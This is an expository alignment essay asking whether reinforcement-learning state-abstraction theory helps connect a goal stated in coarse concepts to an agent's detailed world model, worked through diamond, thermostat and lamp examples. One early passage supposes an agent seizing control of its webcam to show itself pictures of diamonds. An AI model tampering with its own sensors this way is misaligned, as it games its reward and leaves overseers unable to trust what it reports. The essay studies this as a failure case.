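# Does State Abstraction Theory Capture the Hard Part of Ontology Identification?

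## What is ontology identification, and why does state abstraction look relevant?

Ontology identification is the problem of connecting a goal stated in one description of the world to an agent whose model of the world may use different concepts. An ontology here is the set of states, objects and variables that a model uses to describe the world. A chemist's ontology contains atoms and bonds, while a weather forecaster's contains fronts and pressure systems. The problem belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how one can identify a goal's ontology inside a given model of the world, and which kinds of world model make this possible.

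State abstraction is a body of theory from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents that learn from rewards. It describes when a coarse model faithfully summarizes a detailed one. Its central object is a function that maps detailed states to coarse states, which is just what a person would want if their goal was stated in coarse terms and their agent represented the world in detailed ones.

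### The diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015) gives the standard illustration. The task is to specify an agent with vast computing power that makes as much diamond as is physically possible. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The precise goal removes the difficulty of describing complicated human values, and the computing power removes the difficulty of doing things efficiently, so any remaining difficulty must have another source. In a simpler version, the agent's computer is outside the universe the agent acts on, and the agent meets no others like itself. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that ontology identification is the main difficulty left in that version.

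Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, distinguishes two reasons a goal about diamonds might fail to connect to an agent's model of the world. People may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, if quarks are made of something unknown. Or they may know what diamonds are but not how to find them in the agent's model.

Arbital uses AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, to illustrate why it is hard to find diamonds in an agent's model of the world. Each hypothesis is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and predicts what its sensors will register next. Programs that have predicted well get more weight. If the sensor is a webcam, the designers know what a program's output means because it has to match the webcam's data, but they have no similar way to interpret the program's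 internals. One of the best predictors may contain a model of the world down to the last atom, and the designers would still not know its format or where in it to look for diamonds. They also can't just reward the agent when the webcam shows diamonds, because the agent could seize control of the webcam and show itself pictures of them.

One could try to avoid this by fixing the ontology in advance. Arbital gives the example of an agent that considers only simulated universes of classical atoms, in a format its programmers wrote. A routine that counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours can then run directly on every future the agent considers. The scheme breaks in a universe that obeys quantum mechanics, because none of the agent's hypotheses directly describes such a universe. Once the agent sees results from quantum experiments, its simplest hypothesis that fits them is an enormous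 computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what its webcam shows. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe around that computer, and it is unclear what it would do in the real one.

An agent's ontology can change without a discovery in physics. According to Arbital, a realistic agent would think of an aeroplane as wings when doing aerodynamics and as atoms when doing chemistry, and it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovered anything about fundamental physics.

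A commenter on Arbital's article called the whole problem an artifact of the toy example. The commenter argued that diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and say which part is diamond, which everyone agrees is a dead end for real human values. The commenter did grant that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world. The objection is stronger against the agent with the hand-written atomic universe than against AIXI, where nobody wrote the model by hand and the trouble is that nobody can read it.

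The alignment researcher John Wentworth reached the same question by way of human values, and called it the pointers problem. Wentworth claims that human values are a function of latent variables in people's own models of the world, which are variables that people don't observe directly but use to explain what they do observe. Someone who wants a friend to be happy infers the happiness from smiles and tone of voice, but the wish is for the happiness itself. An agent that maximised smiles would make the same mistake as one that collected pictures of diamonds. To help, the agent needs to know which variables in its own model, or which function of them, correspond to the happiness in the person's model. There may be no such function, as in Wentworth's running example of a person whose model contains ghosts. Happiness also has no agreed exact definition to start from, whereas diamond can be defined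 in terms of atoms.

### Decision processes, maps and lifted rewards

Reinforcement learning describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. The usual definition, as in *Hierarchical State Abstraction Based on Structural Information Principles* (2023), has five parts:

- a set S of states;
- a set A of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
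- a reward R, a number that the agent receives at each step;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent seeks one that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps from now counts as 0.81. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. The diamond goal fits this form fairly well. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, scores an agent by the number of carbon atoms bound to four others, added up over time, which amounts to giving each state a reward equal to the amount of diamond in it.

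The setup has two such processes, a detailed ground model and a simpler coarse model in which somebody first stated the goal. A map φ (phi) assigns a coarse state φ(s) to every ground state s. Researchers call this map a state abstraction or an abstraction function. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a minimal example in which the ground states are the non-negative real numbers and φ rounds each one up to a whole number, so 2.1 and 2.9 both become 3.

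With a map in hand, a reward carries over from the coarse model to the ground model in one line:

R(s) = Rcoarse(φ(s))

This formula defines the lifted reward, which gives each ground state the reward of the coarse state it maps to. In the alignment literature, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) composes a utility function with a map between ontologies in the same way.

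For example, suppose an agent controls a thermostat and its goal is to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees, so Rcoarse is 1 inside that range and 0 outside it. Suppose also that its world model tracks the position and velocity of every air molecule. No single molecule has a temperature, but physics supplies a φ that multiplies the average kinetic energy of the molecules' motion from place to place by 2/(3k), where k is Boltzmann's constant, and converts the result from kelvin to degrees Celsius. A huge number of molecular states map to 20 degrees, and they all get a reward of 1.

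But the one-line formula accepts any function as φ, including bad ones. A map that sends every molecular state to "20 degrees" gives full reward to a freezing room. State abstraction theory can help with choosing the map because it provides conditions under which grouping states yields a faithful coarse model. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small example of a map that fails because it merges two ground states, 2a and 2b, although 2a leads to state 3 and 2b leads to state 4. Someone who sees only the merged state cannot tell what comes next without knowing how the process got there, so the coarse description is no longer a Markov decision process faithful to the original.

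Temperature alone has the same defect. Two molecular states may both have a temperature of 20 degrees while a window is open in only one of them, and on a cold day the room with the open window will cool faster under the same heater setting. A faithful coarse model must therefore track whether the window is open as well as the temperature. The transition condition excludes groupings that omit such differences by requiring that, under every action, ground states sharing a coarse state have the same probability of moving to each coarse state.

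Most work on state abstraction runs in the opposite direction from ontology identification. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) starts from a ground model that already has rewards, and defines the reward of a coarse state as a weighted average of the rewards of its ground states, where the weights sum to 1. Ontology identification starts with a reward on coarse states and has to lift it to ground states that have none. If every ground state in a group is given the reward of its coarse state, averaging them returns that same reward whatever the weights. A lifted reward is therefore always consistent with the map used to lift it, but this is weak assurance, because the freezing room example passes the same check.

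### Two views of what the theory contributes

One view holds that state abstraction assumes the hard part of ontology identification is already done. Its definitions start from a known decision process and a known map φ; *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, defines a coarse model only relative to both. A designer working with a model that an agent has learned has neither in usable form. The thermostat's map was easy to write because the numbers in the molecular model were labelled as velocities and masses. If the same information were stored without labels, in an unknown code across a few million numbers, the designer could not apply the formula for temperature. On this view, a theorem about what follows from φ applies only after the hard part is done. Arbital's discussion of AIXI does not mention state abstraction, but it supplies the argument's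 premise that an accurate model can be present while nobody is able to find the diamonds in it.

On the opposing view, φ is unknown, but nobody can search for it without a criterion for a correct map. The theory's conditions provide that criterion, and they rule out some maps. For example, in the thermostat's coarse model, turning up the heater makes a cool room warmer. A map that sends everything to 20 degrees contradicts this, because under it the temperature never changes. One can discover the contradiction by running the ground model with the heater on and off, without knowing which of its numbers are velocities. Soares and Fallenstein defend foundational research in general on similar grounds, using chess as an analogy. They argue that a definition of checkmate and a description of the game as a tree of moves do not yield a practical program, since the full tree is far too large to build,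 but that without them it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut.

The disagreement is partly a matter of degree. If the conditions leave only a few candidate maps and a feasible search can find them, we can solve for the missing φ like any other unknown. If they leave a great many, or if the search is as hard as understanding the ground model from scratch, the criterion is correct but gives little help in finding φ.

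### Four questions inside "the hard part"

The hard part of ontology identification covers at least four questions, though it is described as one thing in both views. The theory could do well on some questions and badly on others.

On whether a correct map exists, Soares finds it intuitively plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds in it has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms, but he adds that the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases. Carbon-14 is a mild edge case because it forms the same kind of chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. A goal written before anyone knew of neutrons does not settle whether it counts as carbon. Yudkowsky's definition includes it by allowing any number of neutrons, but only someone who already knows about neutrons can add that clause.

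The map may not be unique. Suppose the ground model contains two rooms that behave identically, each with its own heater, and the goal concerns only one of them. A map that swaps the rooms and their heaters would pass every test of how the model behaves, but using it would reward the agent for warming the wrong room.

A test that accepts or rejects a single candidate map is of limited use for finding the right one when there are many candidates. With 3 coarse states and only 20 ground states, there are 3²⁰ possible maps, about 3.5 billion, and a model of any real environment has far more than 20 states.

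A person can't fully check the transition condition for a proposed map, because the condition covers every ground state and every action, and they can try the map only on some. Arbital's example of the agent with the atomic universe shows what such a check can miss. In the example, the agent's simulated physics reproduces everything the programmers had observed when they built it. Their diamond counter would have given the right answer on every specimen they could have tested, until someone ran a quantum experiment.

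## What does the theory guarantee once the ground model and the map are given?

If a designer knows every transition probability of the ground model and already has a map φ that meets two conditions, state abstraction theory guarantees that a plan that is optimal in the coarse model is also optimal in the ground model. The proof is short and shows where each assumption is used.

### The two conditions

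Let Pφ(z′ | s, a) be the chance that action a takes ground state s to some ground state that φ maps to the coarse state z′. It is the sum of P(s′ | s, a) over all s′ with φ(s′) = z′. The conditions apply to every pair of ground states s₁ and s₂ with φ(s₁) = φ(s₂):

- transition condition: Pφ(z′ | s₁, a) = Pφ(z′ | s₂, a) for every action a and every coarse state z′;
- reward condition: R(s₁) = R(s₂), and if rewards also depend on the action, the same equality for every action.

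*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) calls such groupings homogeneous and uses them to build a smaller model whose solution also solves the original. A grouping that meets both conditions is a bisimulation, which the survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) also calls a "model-irrelevance abstraction".

In a small example, a room is cold or warm and contains a lamp that is on or off, which gives four ground states. The map φ drops the lamp. Heating a cold room with the lamp off leads to a warm room with the lamp off (probability 0.6), a warm room with the lamp on (0.2) or no change (0.2). Heating a cold room with the lamp on leads to a warm room with the lamp on (0.8) or no change (0.2). The two sets of probabilities differ for every ground state, but both add up to 0.8 for "warm" and 0.2 for "cold", which is all the transition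 condition requires. Heating a warm room keeps it warm, and switching the heater off makes any room cold at the next step. The reward is 1 in a warm room and 0 in a cold one.

In ontology identification the coarse model exists before anyone looks for a map, and it has transition probabilities of its own. The probability that grouped states share must then also equal the one in that model:

Pφ(z′ | s, a) = Pcoarse(z′ | φ(s), a)

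The second form of the transition condition is stronger than the first, and it is the one that matters when the coarse model is given in advance. A map that sends all four ground states to "warm" meets the first form, because every action leads from "warm" to "warm" with certainty. It fails the second, because switching the heater off in the coarse model makes a warm room cold.

### Why a plan made in the coarse model is optimal

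The optimal value V\*(s) of a state is the largest expected discounted sum of rewards that any policy can earn from there. Value iteration is a standard way to compute it. It starts with V₀(s) = 0 for every state and then repeats the update

Vₙ₊₁(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Vₙ(s) is the most that an agent can expect to earn if only the next n rewards count. Each round shrinks the largest remaining error by at least a factor of γ, so the values converge to V\*. The same procedure on the coarse model, with Pcoarse and Rcoarse, converges to the coarse optimal values.

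The claim is that the two computations agree at every round, so that Vₙ(s) = Vcoarse,ₙ(φ(s)) for every ground state s. The proof is by induction:

1. At round 0 both sides are 0.
2. Suppose the claim holds at round n. Then Vₙ(s′) is the same for all next states s′ in one group. The terms of the sum can be collected group by group, which turns Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ(s′) into Σ Pφ(z′ | s, a) Vcoarse,ₙ(z′), now summed over coarse states.
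3. By the transition condition, Pφ(z′ | s, a) equals Pcoarse(z′ | φ(s), a). The sum is now exactly the one in the coarse update.
4. By the reward condition, R(s) = Rcoarse(φ(s)). Every action therefore scores the same in s as in φ(s), the best scores are equal, and the claim holds at round n + 1.

Since the two sides agree at every round, their limits agree too, and V\*(s) = Vcoarse\*(φ(s)).

In the room with the lamp and γ = 0.95, the value of a warm room is 1, 1.95 and 2.85 in the first three rounds, and the value of a cold room is 0, 0.76 and 1.63. The values converge to 20 for a warm room and about 18.77 for a cold one, whether the lamp is on or off.

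The result about plans follows from step 4. To act in the ground model, the agent looks up φ(s) and takes the action that is best there. Because every action has the same score in both models, that action is also best in s. *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (2025) proves a version of the theorem for tasks with a fixed number of steps, costs in place of rewards, and probabilities that may change over time. The proof works backwards from the last step but collects terms in the same way.

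The transition condition also ensures that a given map yields only one coarse model. When grouped states move differently, building a coarse model from the ground model requires choosing how much weight each ground state gets in the average. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* points out that this freedom makes many coarse models possible for a single map. If the condition holds, grouped states have equal probabilities, so every choice of weights gives the same average.

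### Five kinds of abstraction

Bisimulation is a demanding standard, and researchers have proposed looser ones. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts the proposals into five kinds. Four of the five use action values. Qπ(s, a) is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and then following policy π, and Q\*(s, a) is the same quantity if the agent then acts optimally.

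| Kind | What grouped states must share | Is an optimal coarse plan optimal in the ground model? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Rewards, and probabilities of moving to each coarse state | Yes |
| Qπ | The value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| Q\* | The optimal value of every action | Yes |
| a\* | An optimal action and its value | Yes |
| π\* | An optimal action | Not always |

The table runs from finest to coarsest. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* restates this ordering as a theorem that every map of one kind is also a map of all the kinds below it. The first step of the ordering holds if "every policy" means every policy that treats grouped states alike. Without that restriction, it can fail. For example, the map that drops the lamp is of the model kind, but a policy that heats the room only when the lamp is on gives different values to two cold rooms that differ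 only in the lamp.

Looser kinds of abstraction allow more states to be merged. Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* gives the example of a grid world with four variables: the agent's two coordinates, plus a colour and a counter that can each take d values. The Q\* kind needed the coordinates and the colour, the a\* kind only the coordinates, and the π\* kind only one coordinate. The number of states therefore grew with d² in the ground model and with d under the Q\* kind, and did not depend on d under the other two. But a plan made with the π\* kind was suboptimal in the ground model.

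A smaller case shows how merging states that share an optimal action can mislead a planner. Suppose an agent can go to state x, where the reward is 0 at every step, or to state w, where it is 0.3. Elsewhere, a state y gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent's actions make no difference in x or y, so the two states share an optimal action and the π\* kind of abstraction allows merging them. With equal weights, the merged state gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. A planner using the coarse model would therefore send the agent to x, where it gets no reward, instead of w.

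### What happens when the reward changes

The a\* kind merges many states and still preserves optimal plans, which seems to be the best tradeoff in the table. But like the Qπ and Q\* kinds, it has a weakness that matters for ontology identification.

A robot is in a corridor between an east room and a west room. It may be facing north or south, and it can turn left or right and drive into a room, where it stays. It receives a reward of 1 at every step in either room and no reward in the corridor. With γ = 0.95, staying in a room forever has a value of 20, so either action in the corridor has a value of 0.95 × 20 = 19, whichever way the robot is facing and whatever policy it follows later. All four looser kinds therefore allow a map that merges "corridor, facing north" with "corridor, facing south" and keeps the two rooms separate.

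If the reward changes so that only the east room gives one, it is still a function of coarse states, because the map keeps the rooms apart. But a robot facing north must turn right to reach the east room, and a robot facing south must turn left. A policy whose only input is "corridor" must treat both cases alike. If it always turns right, it receives 19 from one starting position and 0 from the other.

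The transition condition would have excluded this map, because turning left from the two positions leads to different coarse states. That condition does not involve rewards. If a map meets it, the proof above works for any reward that depends only on the coarse state, including rewards nobody had thought of when the map was made. The looser kinds are defined by comparing sums of rewards, so a grouping that is safe under one reward may fail under another.

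Q\* and a\* abstractions also have to be built in an order that ontology identification doesn't permit. To find out which states share optimal values, a designer must first know the ground reward and solve the ground model for it. Walsh and colleagues describe the resulting discovery times as "admittedly daunting", and justify them by reusing one abstraction across many related tasks. Ontology identification adds a second problem, because the ground model has no reward until somebody lifts one through φ, the map the designer is trying to find.

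A designer could use the looser kinds to check a candidate map by lifting the reward through it, solving the ground model and comparing values within groups. The corridor map passes this check when both rooms give reward, so passing offers little assurance if the goal may later change. Checking the model kind requires the ground model, but not a solution or a ground reward. In slides proposing a looser criterion for ignoring features of a state, Jong and Stone objected that the older test requires the true model of the environment.

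### Homomorphisms

The merged corridor is still a natural thing to want, because a person giving the robot directions would say "go east" whichever way it was facing. Ravindran and Barto's homomorphisms permit this merger by letting the map rename actions as well as states.

As Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) restate the definition in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, a homomorphism consists of a map φ on states and, for each ground state s, a map gₛ from ground actions to coarse actions. For every state s, action a and coarse state z′ it must satisfy

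Pφ(z′ | s, a) = Pcoarse(z′ | φ(s), gₛ(a))

R(s, a) = Rcoarse(φ(s), gₛ(a))

These are the same transition and reward conditions, except that the coarse model has its own names for actions. If gₛ leaves every action's name unchanged, φ's grouping of states is a bisimulation.

In the corridor, gₛ translates "turn right" as "go east" when the robot faces north and as "go west" when it faces south. After this renaming, both positions lead to the same coarse states under the same coarse actions, so the merger meets the transition condition. The merger also still works after the change of reward, because the coarse plan is "go east" and the robot can carry it out by choosing whichever turn gₛ translates as "go east". This requires every coarse action to have at least one corresponding ground action in every state, which the definition guarantees by requiring each gₛ to cover all the coarse actions.

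Renaming actions suits ontology identification because a person's concepts of actions may differ from the agent's as much as their concepts of objects do. For example, an agent's actions might be motor currents, while the goal comes from a model with the action "go east". However, a designer has to find gₛ for every state in addition to φ, and the extra freedom in the map lets more maps satisfy the theory's conditions.

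### The reward condition no longer rejects anything

In the usual application of the theory, the ground reward is given first, and the reward condition rules out maps that merge states with different rewards. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that must walk down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. The agent's distance from the exit matters and its sideways position does not, so a map can drop the sideways position. Suppose there were also a reward for touching the left wall. The transitions would not change, so the map would still meet the transition condition, but it would fail the reward condition because it would merge states with different rewards. It should fail, since an agent using it could not aim for the wall.

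In ontology identification the ground reward is the lifted reward. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then

R(s₁) = Rcoarse(φ(s₁)) = Rcoarse(φ(s₂)) = R(s₂)

The reward condition therefore holds for every map, even one that assigns coarse states at random. Only the transition condition can reject a candidate.

This removes a safeguard. In the hallway, the reward condition would rule out a map that left out something valuable, because the ground reward was an independent record of what was valuable. Ontology identification has no such record. If a person's goal is about one feature of the world and φ tracks another, the lifted reward is wrong in the same way as φ, so comparing the two cannot reveal the error. The proof step that used the reward condition still holds, but only because the lifted reward satisfies that condition by definition.

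The transition condition still applies in full, and it rules out more maps because the coarse model is given in advance. A person's model of the thermostat's room contains many claims about which states follow which under each action, and a wrong map can fail on any of them. The more detailed those claims are, the more maps the condition can reject. A coarse model with two states and one action, in which each state persists, would exclude very few.

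### When the conditions hold only approximately

Exact equality is rare in practice. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* includes an experiment with 100 states and three actions, where each action leads to one of two randomly chosen states with equal probability. No two states had identical optimal action values, so exact merging did not reduce the number of states. A bisimulation could not have merged any states either, because states that meet both exact conditions always have identical optimal action values.

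A small tolerance helped a good deal in one of the same paper's tests, Taxi, where the agent drives passengers to their destinations. Merging states whose optimal action values differed by no more than 0.02 to 0.025 reduced the number of states without hurting performance. With larger tolerances, both the number of states and performance fell sharply. The paper attributes this drop in performance to the task having a goal, because the agent earns nothing once the merged states hide something it needs to reach that goal.

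The paper also bounds the loss when the two conditions hold only approximately. Suppose that grouped states have rewards within ε of each other, and that their probabilities of moving to each coarse state are also within ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 and N ground states, an agent that follows the optimal coarse plan loses at most

2ε(1 + γ(N − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

compared with the best ground policy. The bound is 0 when ε is 0, as the exact theorem requires, but it grows quickly. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.95 and only four ground states it is 616, although no policy can earn more than 20. To get below 20, ε would have to be smaller than about 0.0003.

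We can get a more useful figure by measuring the transition error as a total variation distance and using the fact that a lifted reward has no error. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. If the coarse model gives a warm room probability 0.80, the ground model gives it 0.79, and the only alternative is a cold room, the distance is 0.01. Suppose the distance is at most 0.01 for every ground state and action, and fix a policy that chooses actions based on the coarse state.

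Let D be the largest difference, over all ground states, between the policy's true value V(s) and the value Vcoarse(φ(s)) that the coarse model predicts for it. The immediate rewards are equal and cancel, which leaves two sources of error in what comes next. The value of the next state may itself be off by up to D. The two models may also disagree about which coarse state comes next, and since coarse values lie between 0 and 20, a disagreement of 0.01 changes the expected value by at most 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. Both errors are one step away, so both are multiplied by 0.95:

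D ≤ 0.95 × D + 0.95 × 0.01 × 20

Moving the D terms to one side gives

D ≤ 0.95 × 0.01 × 20 / 0.05 = 3.8

The coarse model's prediction of the policy's return is therefore off by at most 3.8 out of a possible 20. The general bound is γε / (1 − γ)², where ε is now the total variation distance.

This is a form of what reinforcement learning researchers call the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the usual derivation is somewhat pessimistic. It adds a fresh error at every step, as if the models could go on diverging after they had already diverged completely. They tracked instead how much the two distributions over states still overlap, which after t steps is at least 0.99ᵗ in this case. Their argument carries over to a ground and a coarse model, because two processes that are in the same coarse state will still agree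 after the next step with probability at least 0.99. The bound becomes

1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ε)) = 20 − 16.81 ≈ 3.19

A simple case shows that no better bound is possible without further assumptions. In one model, a warm room stays warm forever and is worth 20. In the other, it has a 1% chance at each step of becoming cold forever and is worth 16.81. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes Lobel and Parr's result to mean that improvements have to come from how a model is trained, not from a sharper analysis.

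These figures are for a fixed policy. An agent that chooses its policy by planning in the coarse model can lose up to twice as much compared with the best ground policy, because the model may overvalue the chosen plan by up to 3.8 and undervalue the best one by the same amount. The doubling still holds if the best ground policy uses details that φ leaves out, because the same recursion bounds the difference between the optimal values of the two models. The loss is at most 7.6, or about 6.4 with Lobel and Parr's figure.

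The strength of this guarantee depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0.99, the maximum value is 100. The same 1% error then gives a bound of 99 under the simple result for a fixed policy, which guarantees almost nothing, and about 50 under Lobel and Parr's. An agent with long-term goals therefore needs a much closer match between the models than one with short-term goals. The error must also be small for every action in every ground state, not just on average, because an agent that plans in the coarse model may steer toward states whose value that model overestimates.

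Zhao and colleagues argue that exact preservation of rewards and transitions is often too restrictive for practical use, and they relax it in another way. In their framework, the value of a coarse state is a weighted average of the values of ground states. This is reasonable for saving computing time on a known task, but it is a weaker assurance for someone trying to carry over a goal, because an average can be high while some of the ground states in it are very bad.

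### Optimal for which reward?

Each of these results compares two quantities that depend on the same map, φ. In the equation V\*(s) = Vcoarse\*(φ(s)), the left side adds up the lifted reward, which φ defines, and the right side adds up the coarse reward, starting from the coarse state φ(s). An error in what φ refers to affects both sides equally, so it doesn't change whether the equation holds.

Suppose a person's coarse model has a state called "diamond present", and that in this model pressing carbon tends to produce diamond and burning it in oxygen destroys it. Suppose also that φ maps ground states containing some other material to this state, and that this material appears and disappears with the same probabilities under the same actions. Both conditions then hold, and every step of the induction is valid. The agent makes as much of the other material as it can, and by the theorem, its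 plan is optimal. The right map may also satisfy both conditions.

The approximate bounds have the same limitation. If the transition error is 0, the bound is 0 whether φ tracks diamond or the wrong material. A designer who has established a bound of 3.8 knows how closely the coarse model predicts the lifted reward a policy will earn, but not whether earning it involves any diamond. That depends on φ, which the proof took as given.

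## How many maps satisfy the conditions?

A map to the wrong material can meet both conditions, but we can't tell from this alone whether such maps are common or rare. In a small enough model, we can check every map and count those that meet both conditions.

### A ground model with two lamps

Suppose the ground state is a pair of bits (x, y) that record whether each of two lamps is on (1) or off (0). The action "try" turns each 0 into a 1 with probability 0.5, independently of the other bit, and leaves each 1 unchanged. The action "clear" sets both bits to 0. The coarse model has a single lamp, with one bit z that follows the same rules. The reward is 1 when z = 1 and 0 otherwise.

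A map assigns 0 or 1 to each of the four ground states, so there are 2⁴ = 16 maps. Two of them send every ground state to the same coarse state, which leaves 14 maps onto {0, 1}. Only the transition condition can reject any of these, and it narrows them down in three steps:

1. "Clear" takes every ground state to (0,0), and in the coarse model it always makes z = 0. So (0,0) must map to 0. Seven maps fail this test.
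2. "Try" never changes (1,1). In the coarse model it turns z = 0 into z = 1 half the time, so (1,1) cannot map to 0. Three more maps fail, including the one that gives 1 when x and y differ.
3. From (0,0), "try" leads to each of the four ground states with probability 0.25. In the coarse model, z becomes 1 with probability 0.5, so exactly two ground states must map to 1.

Four maps reach the third step:

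| Map | Ground states sent to 1 | Chance of z = 1 after "try" from (0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| x AND y | (1,1) | 0.25 |
| x | (1,0), (1,1) | 0.5 |
| y | (0,1), (1,1) | 0.5 |
| x OR y | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | 0.75 |

AND gives a probability that is too low, and OR gives one that is too high. The maps φ = x and φ = y also pass for every other state and action, because each lamp follows the coarse rules whatever the other lamp does. So exactly two of the 14 maps pass.

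OR fails only because the coarse model specifies its own transition probabilities. The three states with at least one lamp on form a consistent group, because "try" never leaves it, "clear" always does, and "try" enters it from (0,0) with probability 0.75. OR is therefore a faithful summary of the ground model, but it describes a lamp that "try" is more likely to turn on than the lamp in the coarse model. If grouped states only had to agree with one another, six of the 14 maps would pass: x, y, OR, and the same three with 0 and 1 exchanged.

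Rejecting 12 of 14 candidates without knowing what either bit stands for is an achievement, but the two remaining maps describe different lamps. After one "try" from (0,0), x and y differ with probability 0.5, so half the time one map gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Running the model longer can't show which map is right, because both satisfy the transition condition exactly.

As long as the agent has only these two actions, the disagreement is harmless. Trying at every step is optimal under both rewards, and it eventually turns on both lamps. The choice of map would matter if the agent could also change one bit alone, for example by tampering with it.

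One labelled state is enough to decide between φ = x and φ = y. If a person looks at (1,0) and reports that the lamp they care about is on, φ = y is wrong, and if they report that it is off, φ = x is wrong. Labelling (0,0) or (1,1) would not help because the two maps agree there.

Ravindran (2004) points out in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* that every decision process has a single coarsest grouping that meets both conditions. This grouping is unique only relative to a ground reward, which ontology identification lacks, so the label is still needed. A standard algorithm finds the grouping by putting states with the same reward together and then splitting groups until the transition condition holds. If the ground model of the two lamps came with a reward for x, this algorithm would group states by x, and with a reward for y it would group them by y. With no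 reward, it would stop immediately with all four states in one group.

### Symmetries of the coarse model

There is a general way to turn one passing map into others. Let σ be a symmetry of the coarse model, here a renaming of its states that leaves its dynamics unchanged:

Pcoarse(σ(z′) | σ(z), a) = Pcoarse(z′ | z, a)

Suppose φ passes the transition condition, and let ψ be the map that applies φ and then σ, so that ψ(s) = σ(φ(s)). Then

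Pψ(z′ | s, a) = Pφ(σ⁻¹(z′) | s, a) = Pcoarse(σ⁻¹(z′) | φ(s), a) = Pcoarse(z′ | ψ(s), a)

The first equality holds because ψ sends a state to z′ exactly when φ sends it to σ⁻¹(z′). The second holds because φ passes, and the third because σ is a symmetry. So ψ passes too, but its lifted reward is Rcoarse(σ(φ(s))) instead of Rcoarse(φ(s)), and the two may reward different ground states.

Suppose the person's model also contains two lamps, left and right, and the reward is for the left one only. Twenty-four maps match the four ground states one-to-one with the four coarse states. Two of them satisfy the conditions, and swapping left and right turns one into the other.

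Symmetries of this kind are common in models that contain objects. Ravindran describes them as permutations that exchange all the features of one object with those of another, and calls the objects interchangeable if the exchange is a symmetry. Five identical lamps on one switch have 5! = 120 such permutations, so for any correct map, 119 others also satisfy the conditions. The harm depends on the goal. If the reward is the number of lamps that are on, all 120 maps give the same reward. If the reward is for one particular lamp, 24 of the maps assign it to the right lamp and 96 to a wrong one.

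The first example, where the person's model had only one lamp, is different. That coarse model has no symmetry except the one that changes nothing, because exchanging 0 and 1 would make "clear" turn the lamp on. Two maps passed because the ground model contained two copies of what the coarse model describes.

The copies can differ in some respects. Suppose the ground model has a third bit w, an indicator light. Each "try" sets w to the value x had just before, and "clear" resets it. No bit records the earlier value of y. Exchanging x and y would now change the ground dynamics, but φ = x and φ = y both still satisfy the conditions, because the coarse model has nothing corresponding to w. Ravindran gives a related example, in which one state leads to three others with unequal probabilities, and all three then lead to the same place with the same reward. No symmetry exchanges the three states,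 but a coarse model can still merge them.

### Larger ground models and richer coarse models

The number of copies tends to grow as the ground model grows. With n lamps on the switch and the same one-lamp coarse model, exactly n maps pass, one for each lamp. This is because a state with z = 1 must keep z = 1 under "try", so turning on more lamps can never take φ from 1 to 0, and because, from any state with φ = 0, exactly half of the states that "try" can reach must map to 1.

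Suppose that turning on lamp i alone gives φ = 1. Then every state with lamp i on maps to 1. Those are half of all states, so the rest map to 0, and φ is 1 exactly when lamp i is on. Now suppose that no single lamp does this. For each lamp, half of the states with the lamp on map to 1. Half of all states map to 1, so half of the states with the lamp off must do so too. Since turning a lamp on never takes φ from 1 to 0, these equal shares mean that no lamp affects φ, so φ is constant and fails the conditions.

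With three lamps, 3 of the 254 maps onto {0, 1} satisfy the conditions, and with four lamps, 4 of 65,534 do. The share shrinks very quickly, but the number rises, and the number matters more for ontology identification because each additional map that satisfies the conditions is another thing the goal could turn out to be about.

The same thing happens whenever a ground model has parts that the rest of the model doesn't influence. Ravindran studies maps that keep some variables and drop the others, as φ = x does. The transition condition allows this if no dropped variable influences a kept one. In one of Ravindran's examples, where a robot delivers coffee on a rainy day, a map can keep the robot's location and whether it has coffee, and drop whether it has an umbrella. Each self-contained set of variables in a ground model gives one such map, and a large model may have very many. A map that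 keeps only one of these sets passes if the set behaves like the person's coarse model.

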